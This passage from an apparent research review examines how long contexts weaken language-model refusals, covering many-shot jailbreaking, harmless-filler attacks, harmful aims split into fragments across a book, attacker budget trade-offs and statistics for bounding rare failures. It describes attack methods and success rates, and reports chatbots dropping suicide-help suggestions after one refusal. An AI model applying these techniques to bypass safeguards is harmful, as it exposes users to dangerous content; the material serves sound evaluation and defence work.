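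Lu, Gallagher and colleagues separately tested whether drift from the default persona is linked to harm. They asked a model to play a role in the first turn, then asked it a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the default persona, the more often the model answered harmfully, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The roles were assigned and included demons as well as angels, so this is weaker evidence about drift that arises by itself.

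Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, found that a chatbot can stop recommending outside help after the user declines it once. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined every suggestion to seek outside help. Almost all first replies included such a suggestion. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the user could decline an average of 9.94 times, out of a maximum of ten, and still get another recommendation. The average was almost zero for Claude Opus 5.5, which usually stopped after the user first declined. In all five pairs of consecutive model versions, the newer one persisted less.

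The four Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, so a low number is not necessarily a safety failure. Nepal and colleagues also consider it unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. For tests of long context, it is more useful to know that many chatbots changed their behavior after the user declined once. A test that places the same disclosure after 100,000 tokens of unrelated text would miss this change because the user never declines the recommendation.

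### Benign tests with a live user

Users who don't intend to attack the model still choose each message in response to its last answer. Someone who doesn't realise that a request is dangerous may reword it until the model answers, unintentionally searching for a context with a low refusal rate, though less efficiently than an attacker would. A conversation can therefore fall between a benign and an adversarial long context, unlike a build log that existed before anyone made the request.

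Recorded conversations are an imperfect way to test how a model handles escalation. If a tester replays the user's messages to a new model, those messages still respond to the old model's answers, so the new model gets a conversation history, but the user never reacts to what it says. Users also tend to stop once they have what they want, so long records of repeated requests probably over-represent conversations in which the old model kept refusing.

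A simulated user with an ordinary goal avoids both problems, although it may behave differently from a person. Testers could copy such a conversation at several points, add the same harmful request to each copy, and compare the refusal rates with those for the same request in new conversations. This would show whether ordinary conversation makes the model less likely to refuse. It would still overstate how well the model resists an attacker, who uses each answer to decide what to try next.

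## Attacks assembled from harmless text

An attacker can build almost the whole context from harmless text, such as essays, general-knowledge questions or chapters of old novels. A filter for harmful content would find little to flag. Many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, fills the context with harmful text, and an escalating conversation eventually turns to something harmful. Three studies of attacks built from harmless text compare harmful filler with harmless filler, or plain requests with concealed ones, in the same models.

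### Harmful and harmless filler under the same instruction

Kim and colleagues selected 50 harmful requests that models including Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o refused when no filler preceded them. They then tested eight open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, placing each request after up to 128,000 tokens of filler. The filler was harmful question-and-answer pairs, harmless pairs, a single pair repeated many times, essays by the investor Paul Graham, or Latin placeholder text. In the main runs, the context began with an adversarial instruction written to make the model comply.

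The table gives the highest success rate that four kinds of filler reached at any length in the six larger models.

| Model | No filler | Harmful pairs | Harmless pairs | Essays | Placeholder prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 87% | 71% | 68% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36% | 79% | 59% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7% | 26% | 26% | 29% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 36% | 32% | 32% | 34% |
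| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 10% | 22% | 44% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 85% | 90% | 91% | 95% |

Averaged over the six models, the highest rates were 54% with harmful pairs, 50% with harmless pairs, 51% with essays and 47% with placeholder prose. An attacker who can choose the length therefore gains little from harmful examples on average, although the best filler varies by model.

The individual figures are rough because each request changes a success rate by two percentage points, and the highest of several rates is partly due to chance. Kim and colleagues repeated most conditions with the examples in five different orders, so their error bars do not include variation from the choice of requests. GPT-4o judged the answers using instructions that focused on whether the model had accepted the request, so the success rates may include answers that agreed to help but contained little of use.

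### Whether length is the main cause

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor in these attacks. They base this mostly on tests that filled 128,000 tokens with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful pairs. At the full length, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 88%, 85% and 80% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B with 92%, 87% and 64%. At half the length, neither model exceeded 31% with any of the three sets. For these two models, reaching the full length mattered more than the number of examples.

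The other four models complied with at most 14% of the requests at the full length. Compliance in the two vulnerable models jumped at the edge of their context windows, where a general breakdown could have contributed. Hadeliya and colleagues saw the opposite change in DeepSeek-V3.1, whose refusals jumped near its own limit.

If length were the main cause, different fillers of the same length should have similar effects. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B with the adversarial instruction and about 8,000 tokens of filler.

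| Filler | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 32 harmful pairs | 2% |
| 8 longer harmful pairs | 6% |
| 128 shorter harmful pairs | 68% |
| 32 harmless pairs | 45% |
| 32 pairs of placeholder text | 47% |
| Placeholder prose | 56% |
| Essays | 91% |

Every row uses the same model, instruction, requests and length, so the range from 2% to 91% must come from the content and format of the filler.

Adding more text did not reliably make the attack stronger. When the added text was essays, five of the six models complied less often at 128,000 tokens than at 8,000, and Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rate fell from 91% to 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Kim and colleagues tested with its safety filters off, complied 16% of the time without essays, 49% at one of the shorter lengths, and 1% at the longest. Testing only at the maximum length would have missed the highest compliance rates for most of these models.

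The topic of harmful examples seems to matter more than the researchers suggest. They found no topic that was consistently more effective, and mixed topics did not beat single ones, although they did in Anthropic's experiments. But Llama 3.2 3B complied with 32% of requests after 256 pairs about crime and with every request after 256 pairs about privacy, up from 7% after 128 pairs about privacy. All 50 requests follow the same filler, so a peculiarity of one context can affect them all, and a smooth curve would require many more contexts.

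The data suggest that the attack does not require any particular kind of content, and that the most dangerous context length depends on both the model and the filler.

### The effect of the instruction

Kim and colleagues also tested harmful pairs after an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. Up to 64,000 tokens, none of the six larger models complied with more than 10% of the requests. At 128,000 tokens, the end of the context window, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 92%, Llama 3.1 70B with 78%, Qwen 2.5 14B with 22%, and the others with 4% or less.

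In most models, the adversarial instruction had a large effect only when combined with filler. Without filler, five models complied with 2% to 10% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 14B complied with 36%. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 3% after the instruction alone and 91% when 8,000 tokens of essays followed it.

Kim and colleagues tested harmless filler only with the adversarial instruction. They did not test it with an ordinary instruction, the combination closest to a benign long context, although they had all the material to do so. Their experiment therefore shows that an attacker can use harmless text, but not that harmless text weakens refusal when nobody is attacking.

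A test that uses incidental text could miss this weakness, because ordinary contexts seldom begin with an instruction to drop all restrictions. Testers could repeat part of a benign test with the same adversarial instruction added to every context. If the instruction reduced refusals much more in long contexts than in short ones, the added length would be helping the attacker, even if the model refused every request without the instruction.

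### An assistant that always answers

Harmless question-and-answer pairs still show an assistant answering every question, which on the Bayesian account may be evidence that it will answer the next one too. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that models pick up a general tendency to respond. As controls, pairs of placeholder text have the same weakness as harmless pairs, because each meaningless question also gets an answer.

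Essays and placeholder prose avoid this objection because they contain no assistant and no answers. They still raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance from 2% to above 40%, so demonstrations of answering cannot be the whole explanation. Dilution is one alternative, and it might also explain why success often fell again at greater lengths, since the filler could eventually dilute the adversarial instruction as well. However, the researchers did not examine the models' internals. They could test the role of demonstrations more directly by having the assistant in the harmless pairs decline some questions for ordinary reasons, such as missing information.

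The version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning behaved in the opposite way. Harmful pairs made harmful answers much more likely than harmless pairs did. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant to harmful pairs but less resistant to harmless ones. Meta, Llama's developer, had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking. That training may have taught the model to treat a run of harmful examples as a warning sign, which is absent from harmless filler.

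This explanation would fit the 70B model's results, where the attack success rate was 2% with harmful pairs and 91% with essays. But the evidence for it comes from one small base model. A base model has not learned to refuse, so its low rate after harmless pairs may mean only that it failed to produce a relevant answer.

Repeating a single pair also worked, but the result depended heavily on the pair. After one harmful pair, Llama 3.1 70B complied with an average of 32% of requests, with a standard deviation of 31 points across five runs. In the main set of harmful pairs, where only the order changed between runs, the standard deviation after one pair was about 3 points. An attacker could try several pairs and keep the most effective one, so the average understates the risk.

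### Related text after the request

The essays and placeholder text were unrelated to the requests. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead put the request first and followed it with harmless filler on the same subject. A language model wrote the filler, which did not contain the answer. The researchers tested four models on 80 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, and used a trained classifier to judge whether the attacks succeeded.

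The table compares this attack with the same requests without filler, with many-shot jailbreaking, and with PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 23.7% | 23.7% | 58% | 23% |
| Related harmless filler | 58.8% | 42.5% | 54.5% | 28.8% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 45.0% | 22.5% | 12.5% | 50.0% |
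| PAIR | 22.0% | 34.6% | 41.3% | 15.3% |

Related filler more than doubled the success rate in Llama. In Gemini, the rate rose from 23% to 28.8%, or about five more requests out of 80, which could be due to chance. Mistral refused less often as the filler grew, but its success rate fell slightly. Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of competence, much as Hadeliya and colleagues did for agents with long filler.

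The filler in this attack contains no adversarial instructions or staged answers, so it is closer to a benign long context than the filler in Kim and colleagues' main runs. A user who asks a question and then pastes several articles on the subject creates a similar context without intending an attack.

### The position of the request and the subject of the filler

Shah and colleagues describe context length itself as a primary cause of the decline in safety, but their own controls suggest that the decline also depends on how the context is arranged. With 20,000 tokens of filler, Llama's success rate fell steadily and it refused more often as the researchers moved the request from the beginning to the end.

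Qwen was also most vulnerable when the request came first. Attacks succeeded least often when the request was a quarter to halfway through the filler, even though Qwen refused least often there. It probably missed the request, so it neither refused nor complied. Counting only refusals would make this position look the most dangerous.

The researchers also varied where a harmful goal appeared in the prompt of a browser agent based on GPT-4o. For every wording they tried, the agent complied more often when the goal came before the page contents and the record of previous actions than when it came after them.

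Benign tests often put the request after a long log, which was the safest position for Llama here. Developers can easily move the request to the end as a precaution, but this does not stop every attack of this kind. Kim and colleagues always put the request at the end, and their attacks still worked when harmless filler followed an adversarial instruction.

In Llama, random web page code had much less effect than related text of the same length. Shah and colleagues suggest that related text draws attention away from the request, while the model mostly ignores random text. Their explanation fits the idea that high-scoring filler dilutes a harmful request more, but they did not measure attention. Web page code also differs from prose in format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of relevance. A fairer control would use the passages written for one request as filler for an unrelated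 request.

Lu and colleagues also found that models were least safe when given the document that belonged to the request. A benign test that puts such documents after the request would therefore have a good chance of revealing the weakness that Shah and colleagues exploited.

The researchers also report initial experiments with SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which agents have harmful side goals. OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task presented alone but was more likely to comply when the task was part of a long agent trajectory. They give no rates and describe no control with a harmless trajectory of the same length.

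### More filler or more attempts

Long filler makes each attempt more expensive. With the same number of tokens, an attacker could send a short request many more times. Shah and colleagues compared the two strategies for Llama with the formulas

N = B / (P + L)

success within the budget = average over requests of 1 − (1 − p)^N

where B is the token budget, P is the length of the request (about 100 tokens), L is the length of the filler, N is the number of attempts, and p is the chance that one attempt succeeds for a given request. They estimated p for each request and filler length from 100 runs.

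With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best filler length was 1,000 tokens, which allows about nine attempts, compared with 100 without filler. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, the best filler length was 10,000 tokens, which allows about five attempts, compared with 500 without filler. Some filler was better than none at every budget tested.

A few attempts with filler can be more likely to succeed than hundreds without it, because filler can greatly raise each attempt's chance of success for requests that almost never work otherwise. Suppose a request has a 0.1% chance of success without filler and a 20% chance with 10,000 tokens of it. The probability of at least one success would be 39% in 500 attempts without filler and 67% in five attempts with it.

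The method of estimating p probably exaggerates the advantage of filler. A request with a 1% chance of success has a 37% chance of failing in all 100 runs. Its estimated chance of success would then be zero, although 500 real attempts would have an over 99% chance of at least one success. This error is largest when p is small and N is large, as with the short prompts. Running 500 attempts without filler on a sample of requests would show how much of the advantage remains.

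The budget also doesn't count writing the filler. Shah and colleagues reason that a small model can write it once in advance, which makes the omission reasonable for an attacker who reuses it. The exact amounts matter less to a tester than the overall result, which is that a few long contexts may reveal more than many repetitions of a short prompt on the same budget.

### Harmful aims split into fragments

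In both of these attacks, the harmful request remained in plain view. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, also concealed the request. They split a harmful aim into pieces of information, scattered them through a book, and ended with a neutral question that asked the model to combine them. The results below come from their revised version of the paper, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*

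The main test used 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, an older public set, in four forms:

- the explicit request, placed word for word in the context;
- two complementary pieces (single-hop);
- three pieces that refer to one another in sequence;
- four pieces whose connection the model has to infer.

The researchers tested each form with no filler, with 16,000 tokens of filler and with 64,000 tokens of filler. The explicit form is a fair stand-in for a test with a benign long context, since the researchers did not select the books to weaken refusal. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. Two other models also scored a sample of the responses, and each pair of models gave the same score at least 96% of the time.

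At 64,000 tokens, the 15 models responded safely on average to 95% of the explicit requests, but to 45% in the single-hop form, 41% in the three-piece form and 40% in the four-piece form. Two models with similar results on explicit requests could differ widely in the single-hop form. GPT-4.1 responded safely to 91% of the explicit requests and 18% in the single-hop form, while the rates for GPT-5.2 were 100% and 82%.

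An independent model checked all 300 sets of fragments and found no fragment that contained a complete request, but 54% of the sets had at least one fragment with some sign of harm. The tested models often complied despite these signs.

### Separating concealment from length

The average safe rates show how much of the decline appears before any filler is present.

| Form of the request | No filler | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
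|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 99.9% | 95.9% | 94.5% |
| Split into fragments | 55.6% | 43.2% | 41.9% |

Without filler, splitting the request lowered the safe rate by about 44 points. Adding 64,000 tokens of filler to explicit requests lowered it by about 5 points. Doing both lowered it by 58 points, roughly 8 more than the sum of the separate effects. Concealing the request by splitting it therefore accounts for most of the average decline. When the request was split, about nine-tenths of the further decline from adding filler had already appeared at 16,000 tokens.

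The average hides very different models. The next table gives safe rates, with the three fragmented forms averaged.

| Model | Explicit, 64,000 tokens | Fragments, no filler | Fragments, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 85% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 81% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 98% | 91% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 100% | 44% | 60% |

GPT-4.1 failed mainly because the aim was concealed, whether or not filler was added. GPT-oss-120b recognised most of the concealed aims in a short context but lost this ability as the context grew longer. Qwen3-Next became safer in longer contexts. A short test with fragments would have revealed GPT-4.1's weakness but made GPT-oss-120b look like the safest of the five models.

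The size of the length effect also depends on which requests are used. When Fu and colleagues repeated the test with 100 HarmBench requests, GPT-oss-120b responded safely to 94% of the fragmented versions without filler and to 69% at 64,000 tokens. The decline was about half as large as with AdvBench.

The fragments could contain technical details that were absent from the original request, so a model that received them could comply by organising information it had been given, whereas a model that received the explicit request had to supply the information itself. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found that documents containing the answer made models less safe even when the question was openly harmful. Some of the 44 points may therefore come from the supplied details rather than from concealment. Testing the explicit request alongside the same fragments would separate the two effects.

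Filler both lengthened the text and moved the fragments apart. The researchers could measure the effect of distance by keeping the fragments together inside 64,000 tokens of text. If models did much better this way, the failure would have more to do with connecting distant passages than with the number of tokens.

### Combining the fragments without recognising the harm

A model can respond safely because it fails to find the fragments. To test for this, Fu and colleagues built harmless tasks with the same structures as the attacks. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash combined the fragments in these tasks correctly at least 95% of the time in every setting. At 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash could still combine the fragments, but its rate of safe responses to the harmful versions had fallen to between 2% and 14%.

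GPT-oss-20b's 99% safe rate on explicit harmful requests at 64,000 tokens may come partly from overlooking the requests. In the same check, when the model had to find a single complete harmless request in a context of that length, its accuracy was 75%, compared with 95% without filler.

More reasoning helped considerably. The table gives GPT-oss-120b's average safe rate on fragmented requests at three settings for how much it reasons before answering.

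| Reasoning effort | No filler | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

The researchers also examined GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning at 16,000 tokens. In 72.7% of all cases at low effort, the model combined the fragments but did not recognise the result as harmful. At high effort, this happened in 13.0% of cases. The model seems able to recognise many of these harmful aims when it reasons for longer. Zhao and colleagues found that long reasoning about a harmless puzzle weakened refusal, so the subject of the reasoning probably matters as much as its length.

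Extra safety training also helped, but it led to more refusals of harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both responded safely to every explicit request, but they differed on fragmented requests, where their safe rates were 82% and 55%, compared with 34% for the original model. In a separate test, they refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts, while the original refused 1.6%.

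Ordinary text will rarely contain a harmful procedure split into convenient pieces. The nearest benign case is probably a research agent that gathers facts on a dangerous subject from several sources and must combine them. Testers could build such cases from real documents and ask for a synthesis without stating a harmful purpose. A test that puts only explicit requests into long documents does not measure how a model handles these cases.

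### Whether the same models do well on both tests

Even if a benign test overstates how often models resist an attack, it could still identify the more resistant models. The results of Fu and colleagues suggest it can. At 64,000 tokens, six of the 15 models responded safely to every explicit request, and the same six had the highest average safe rates on fragmented requests. Across all 15, the rank correlation between the two rates is about 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Without filler, every model's safe rate on explicit requests rounded to 100%, so the short test could not rank them.

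The ranking leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one model, since the six models with perfect explicit results had safe rates of 52% to 78% on fragments. Differences among the explicit results were also small, often one to three requests out of 100. The two conditions used the same requests, books and judge, which makes agreement between them more likely than agreement with an unrelated attack.

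The table from Shah and colleagues compares two less similar attacks, and the four models rank differently on each. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest attack success rate with related harmless filler, at 28.8%, and the highest with many-shot jailbreaking, at 50.0%.

With only four models, this pattern could be chance. If the two rankings were unrelated, the model most resistant to one attack would be the least resistant to the other a quarter of the time. The pattern also changes if we compare each attack with the rate without filler. Related filler raised Gemini's rate by about 6 points but lowered Mistral's, and many-shot jailbreaking lowered Mistral's rate by about 45 points. By this measure, Mistral was the most resistant to both, although lost competence may explain much of its result. Shah and colleagues do not report how many shots they used, so the two attacks may also have differed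 in length.

Models rank similarly on explicit requests and on fragments placed in the same long book, perhaps because both tests require a model to notice harm among unrelated text. Many-shot jailbreaking depends instead on how a model responds to demonstrations, so a model could notice harm well but resist demonstrations poorly, or the reverse. Running many-shot jailbreaking on the 15 models that Fu and colleagues tested would show whether the rankings also agree for that attack.

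## Why an attacker's choice limits what average results show

A ranking shows which models resist better, but a developer also needs to know how often an attacker would succeed. Part of the answer follows from the definitions alone, because a benign test averages over contexts and an attacker chooses among them.

### The average and the maximum

Let f(c, q) be the probability that a model fulfils harmful request q after context c. The benign failure rate B is the average of f over naturally occurring contexts of a given length. The adversarial rate A is the highest success probability an attacker can reach within a stated budget, such as a number of attempts or an amount of computing time.

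Research on image classifiers uses a similar pair of measures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, distinguish adversarial robustness, which depends on whether a worst-case input exists, from probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under random changes. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose an intermediate goal, training models to withstand most changes rather than all. Testers of long contexts could similarly report the failure rate in the worst 1% of benign contexts as well as the average.

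Suppose the attacker may use any natural text, including the text in the benign test. An attacker who picks one of those contexts at random succeeds with probability B. Choosing more carefully can only help, so

A ≥ B

If a model's average failure rate in a benign test is 5%, even an attacker who knows nothing about the model can succeed in 5% of attempts. If the average is 0.1%, the attacker's success rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. The model might fail 0.1% of the time in every context, or it might always fail in one context out of 1,000 and never in the others. Both patterns give the same average, but in the second, an attacker who finds the bad context succeeds every time. A low failure rate in a benign test therefore does not show that a model can resist attacks, although a high one does show that it is vulnerable.

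An upper limit on A would also be an upper limit on B, but experiments rarely provide one. Any attack researchers try gives only a lower limit on A, because a better attack may exist. A weak attack can do worse than no attack, as many-shot jailbreaking did against Mistral 7B in the experiment by Shah and colleagues.

### An attacker who controls only part of the context

The inequality may not hold if the attacker cannot recreate the natural contexts in which the model fails. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, from prompt injections, where someone else tries to change what the system does for its user. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page does not choose the system prompt, the user's task or the agent's earlier actions.

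Suppose an agent fails in 5% of benign sessions, and every failure follows the agent's own record of a particular earlier decision. An attacker who can edit only one web page cannot put that decision into the record, so the attacker's success rate could be zero. A user who controls the whole input could paste in a session containing the record, but the model might treat a pasted record differently from its own history.

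The inequality can still hold when the attacker controls only part of the context. If the rest comes from the same source as in the benign test and has no natural connection to the attacker's part, the attacker can reach the average by supplying ordinary text. This fails when the danger depends on the match between the two parts, as with the requests and documents of Lu and colleagues, because an attacker who plants a document without knowing the request cannot arrange that match.

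### A thousand trials without a failure

If a model's true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

A tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the benign failure rate is below about 0.3%. At exactly that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

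1 − (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 95%

The two 95% figures match because they come from the same equation. After n trials without a failure, a tester cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that n attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The true success rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test does not show this. To show that 1,000 attempts have at most a 5% chance of any success, the tester needs an upper bound of about 0.005% on the success rate per attempt, which takes roughly 58,400 trials without a failure.

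Clean results are still good evidence against common failures, but they are almost no evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a result should shift the odds between a given failure rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts and no failures, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. For 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is 1.3, and for 0.01% and 0.005% it is 1.03.

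### Differences between requests

The calculation for the attacker assumes that every request has the same chance of success. But some requests are much more likely to succeed than others, so the same average can reflect very different risks. The table shows three ways to get an average success rate of 0.3% per attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1,000 attempts at one given request, averaged over requests | 1,000 attempts, each with a random request |
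|---|---|---|
| 0.3% for every request | 95% | 95% |
| Far below 0.3% for most requests, far above it for a few | 29% | 95% |
| 100% for 0.3% of requests, zero for the rest | 0.3% | 95% |

Differences between requests protect against an attacker only if the attacker wants one particular answer rather than any harmful answer.

The second row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for describing how probabilities vary, with parameters of 0.1 and about 33. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this distribution to predict the results of best-of-N attacks, which make N attempts at a request and count it as a success if any of them works. In their model,

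success within N attempts ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is smaller when more requests have a chance of success close to zero. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

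Predictions for much larger budgets are less certain. *Escaping Alignment* disputes that success rates follow a clean power law. Assuming that every request has an equal chance of success can also be misleading. In best-of-N tests on Llama 2 7B, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the success rate against the undefended model rose from 91.4% at 1,200 attempts to 98.0% at 7,200. With one of the existing defences tested, the rate rose only from 17.3% to 22.0%. If all requests had been equally difficult, it would have risen to 68%.

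Inferring the rate for a single answer from a best-of-N result is equally hard. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 50 plain harmful requests, and about 42% of the requests (21) got at least one harmful answer. The average rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.42%, if each of those 21 requests got one harmful answer, to 42%, if all their answers were harmful.

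### Trials that repeat one another

An attacker also gains little from repeated attempts unless they differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a best-of-N result in which every stored response was real, but all were effectively copies of one attempt. Attempts that build on earlier failures, as in an escalating conversation, can succeed much sooner than independent ones.

Benign tests have the same problem when many requests share one context. Suppose a tester puts 50 requests after each of 20 build logs and sees no failures in the 1,000 trials. If the outcome depended only on the log, the tester would really have 20 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 14% instead of 0.3%. For weaker dependence, a common approximation is

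effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of trials, m the number of requests per context, and ρ the correlation between outcomes that share a context. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 1,000 trials to about 170 and raises the upper bound to about 1.8%. Testers who can afford 1,000 trials should therefore use as many different contexts as possible.

### Contexts outside the sample

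The 0.3% bound applies only to the source the contexts came from. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a rule for when a developer has tested enough to release a system, assuming that inputs are independent and that deployment inputs follow a fixed distribution. An attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution, and even a million more samples from it would not cover contexts outside it.

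A source can also contain contexts that are too rare to appear in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the probability that a rare type of case is absent from m test samples but appears at least once among N samples in deployment:

probability ≈ e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

where ε is the share of such cases. If one context in a million makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 contexts followed by 10 million real uses would miss it before release and meet it afterwards with a probability of 99.9%. An attacker who knows what to look for would not have to wait for 10 million uses.

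### When random errors predict adversarial ones

Research on image classifiers provides the best case for learning about attacks from average results. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, studied two kinds of error: those that follow random noise added to an image, and those that follow a small change chosen to fool the classifier. For a classifier with a flat boundary between correct and incorrect answers,

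distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. In a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values, a typical noisy version is at a distance of 5.54. An attacker who can choose the direction of the change therefore needs one less than a twentieth as large.

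The distances that Ford and colleagues measured were mostly close to the formula's values, even though real classifiers do not have flat boundaries. They also used a theorem showing that, for any classifier, at least half of the noisy images must lie within the distance given by the formula of an error. Several published defences that had already failed against better attacks also failed to improve accuracy in noise, so a quick test with random noise would have exposed them.

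The same formula shows that a much better average can add little protection against an attacker. Cutting the error rate in noise by a factor of ten thousand, from 1% to one in a million, moves the nearest error only from a distance of 0.23 to 0.48. The attacker's smallest successful change becomes about twice as large.

Others questioned how far the connection extends beyond noise. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) that robustness to attacks is independent of robustness to common changes such as blur and rotation. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) likewise found that greater robustness to attacks does not imply greater robustness to common corruptions. Ford and colleagues had seen exceptions themselves, such as images with severely altered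 contrast, on which their adversarially trained model was 55% accurate and the ordinary model 85%.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that training on noise and training on attacks both made models more robust to changes in fine detail but less robust to changes that vary slowly across the image, which may explain why fog and contrast became harder. Whether robustness to attacks and robustness to random changes rise together therefore depends on which random changes the tester chooses. These results do not contradict A ≥ B, because the attackers in such experiments could make only small changes, not large ones like fog, and could not use the natural images on which the models failed.

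The argument from noise is hard to apply to long contexts. Random noise pushes an image a little in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose. Build logs contain not even a little staged compliance, so they do not test the attacker's direction. The closest parallel is dilution, because ordinary text and text chosen by an attacker can both cause it. But researchers have not found a formula, like the one for noise, that predicts an attacker's success from the average failure rate.

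*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) reports a more hopeful result from a controlled image task. Ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary between classes, while adversarial errors could be found almost everywhere. But adversarial errors fell by 90% when adversarial images had to resemble the task's real images. This suggests that requiring natural-looking input can restrict an attacker considerably, though it may help less with language models, since attackers have already succeeded with essays and related articles.

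### Forecasting rare failures

Counting failures ignores how close the model came to failing in the other trials. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful output, even if the model normally refused it. They found that the highest probability among n queries tends to follow

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

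where Q(n) is roughly the highest probability to expect among n queries, and C and k come from the riskiest queries in the test. For example, suppose Q is one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The formula then predicts about 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000. A tester could see this rise coming without observing a single harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, but some missed by so much that the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasting too low is the more dangerous mistake, and it happened in 34% of cases.

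Another method needs fewer samples to test a single query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates probabilities of harmful output around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The researchers sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrected for the difference. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful output at that rate.

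Developers can also forecast ordinary misbehaviour directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations instead of the predicted 1.7. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate for GPT-5.4 as assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, but it was usually more accurate where rates had changed substantially.

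These methods can make benign results much more informative, and developers who have the model's output probabilities should use these methods. The results still depend on where the samples come from. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

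### Attackers who adapt

Even a test made up of attacks can greatly underestimate A if the attacks are fixed in advance. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but exceeded 90% for most of them when the researchers adapted their attacks to each one. For one defence, the rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attack. Even for the most resistant of four filters, it reached 71%.

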